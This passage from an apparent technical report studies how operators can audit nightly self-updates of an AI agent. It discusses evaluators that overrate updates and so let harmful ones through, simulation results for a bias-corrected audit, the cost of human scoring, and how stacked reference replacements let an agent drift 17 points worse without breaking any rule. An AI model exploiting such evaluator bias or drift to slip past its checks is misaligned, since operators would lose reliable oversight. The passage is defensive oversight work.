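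Suppose an update makes the agent worse by 0.10, but the evaluator overrates it by 0.25. The update then appears to improve the agent by 0.15, which exceeds the required gain of 0.05. The cautious estimate for a first candidate is 0.15 − 0.25 − 0.13 = −0.23, so the audit rejects it. In simulations with these figures and ten candidates at a time, an audit that ignored overrating let at least one harmful update through in 2,997 of 3,000 attempts, while the full audit let none through.

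The full audit has an advantage only when the evaluator is badly biased. When the overrating was 0.10 or zero, the simpler audit also let no harmful updates through, and it accepted every good one. The full audit accepted only 53% to 76% of the good ones with 5,000 tasks per sample, and needed 20,000 to accept them all. If people provided the trusted scores and spent five minutes on each task, 5,000 tasks would take 417 hours for one measure of one candidate. That might be worthwhile for a major update once a year, but it is not feasible for an agent that revises its notes every night.

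The fixed reference prevents slow drift, as a baseline does in a plant. When the operator replaces the reference, the scheme requires testing the new one against the old, but the permitted losses still add up. If each new reference may score two points out of 100 below the last, and a candidate may score five below the current reference, then after six replacements the agent could be 17 points worse than the original without breaking any rule. But the operator can calculate the total loss in advance and set a limit on it.

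These results come from simulated data with known properties, and nobody has yet tried the scheme on a working agent. Its guarantees also assume that the test tasks resemble the real work. An operator can't freeze a candidate if the supplier changes the model without changing its name, because the version in the trial may then differ from the one that passed the audit. Operators using such a scheme therefore need a fixed model version, or a contract that requires the supplier to tell them before changing the model.
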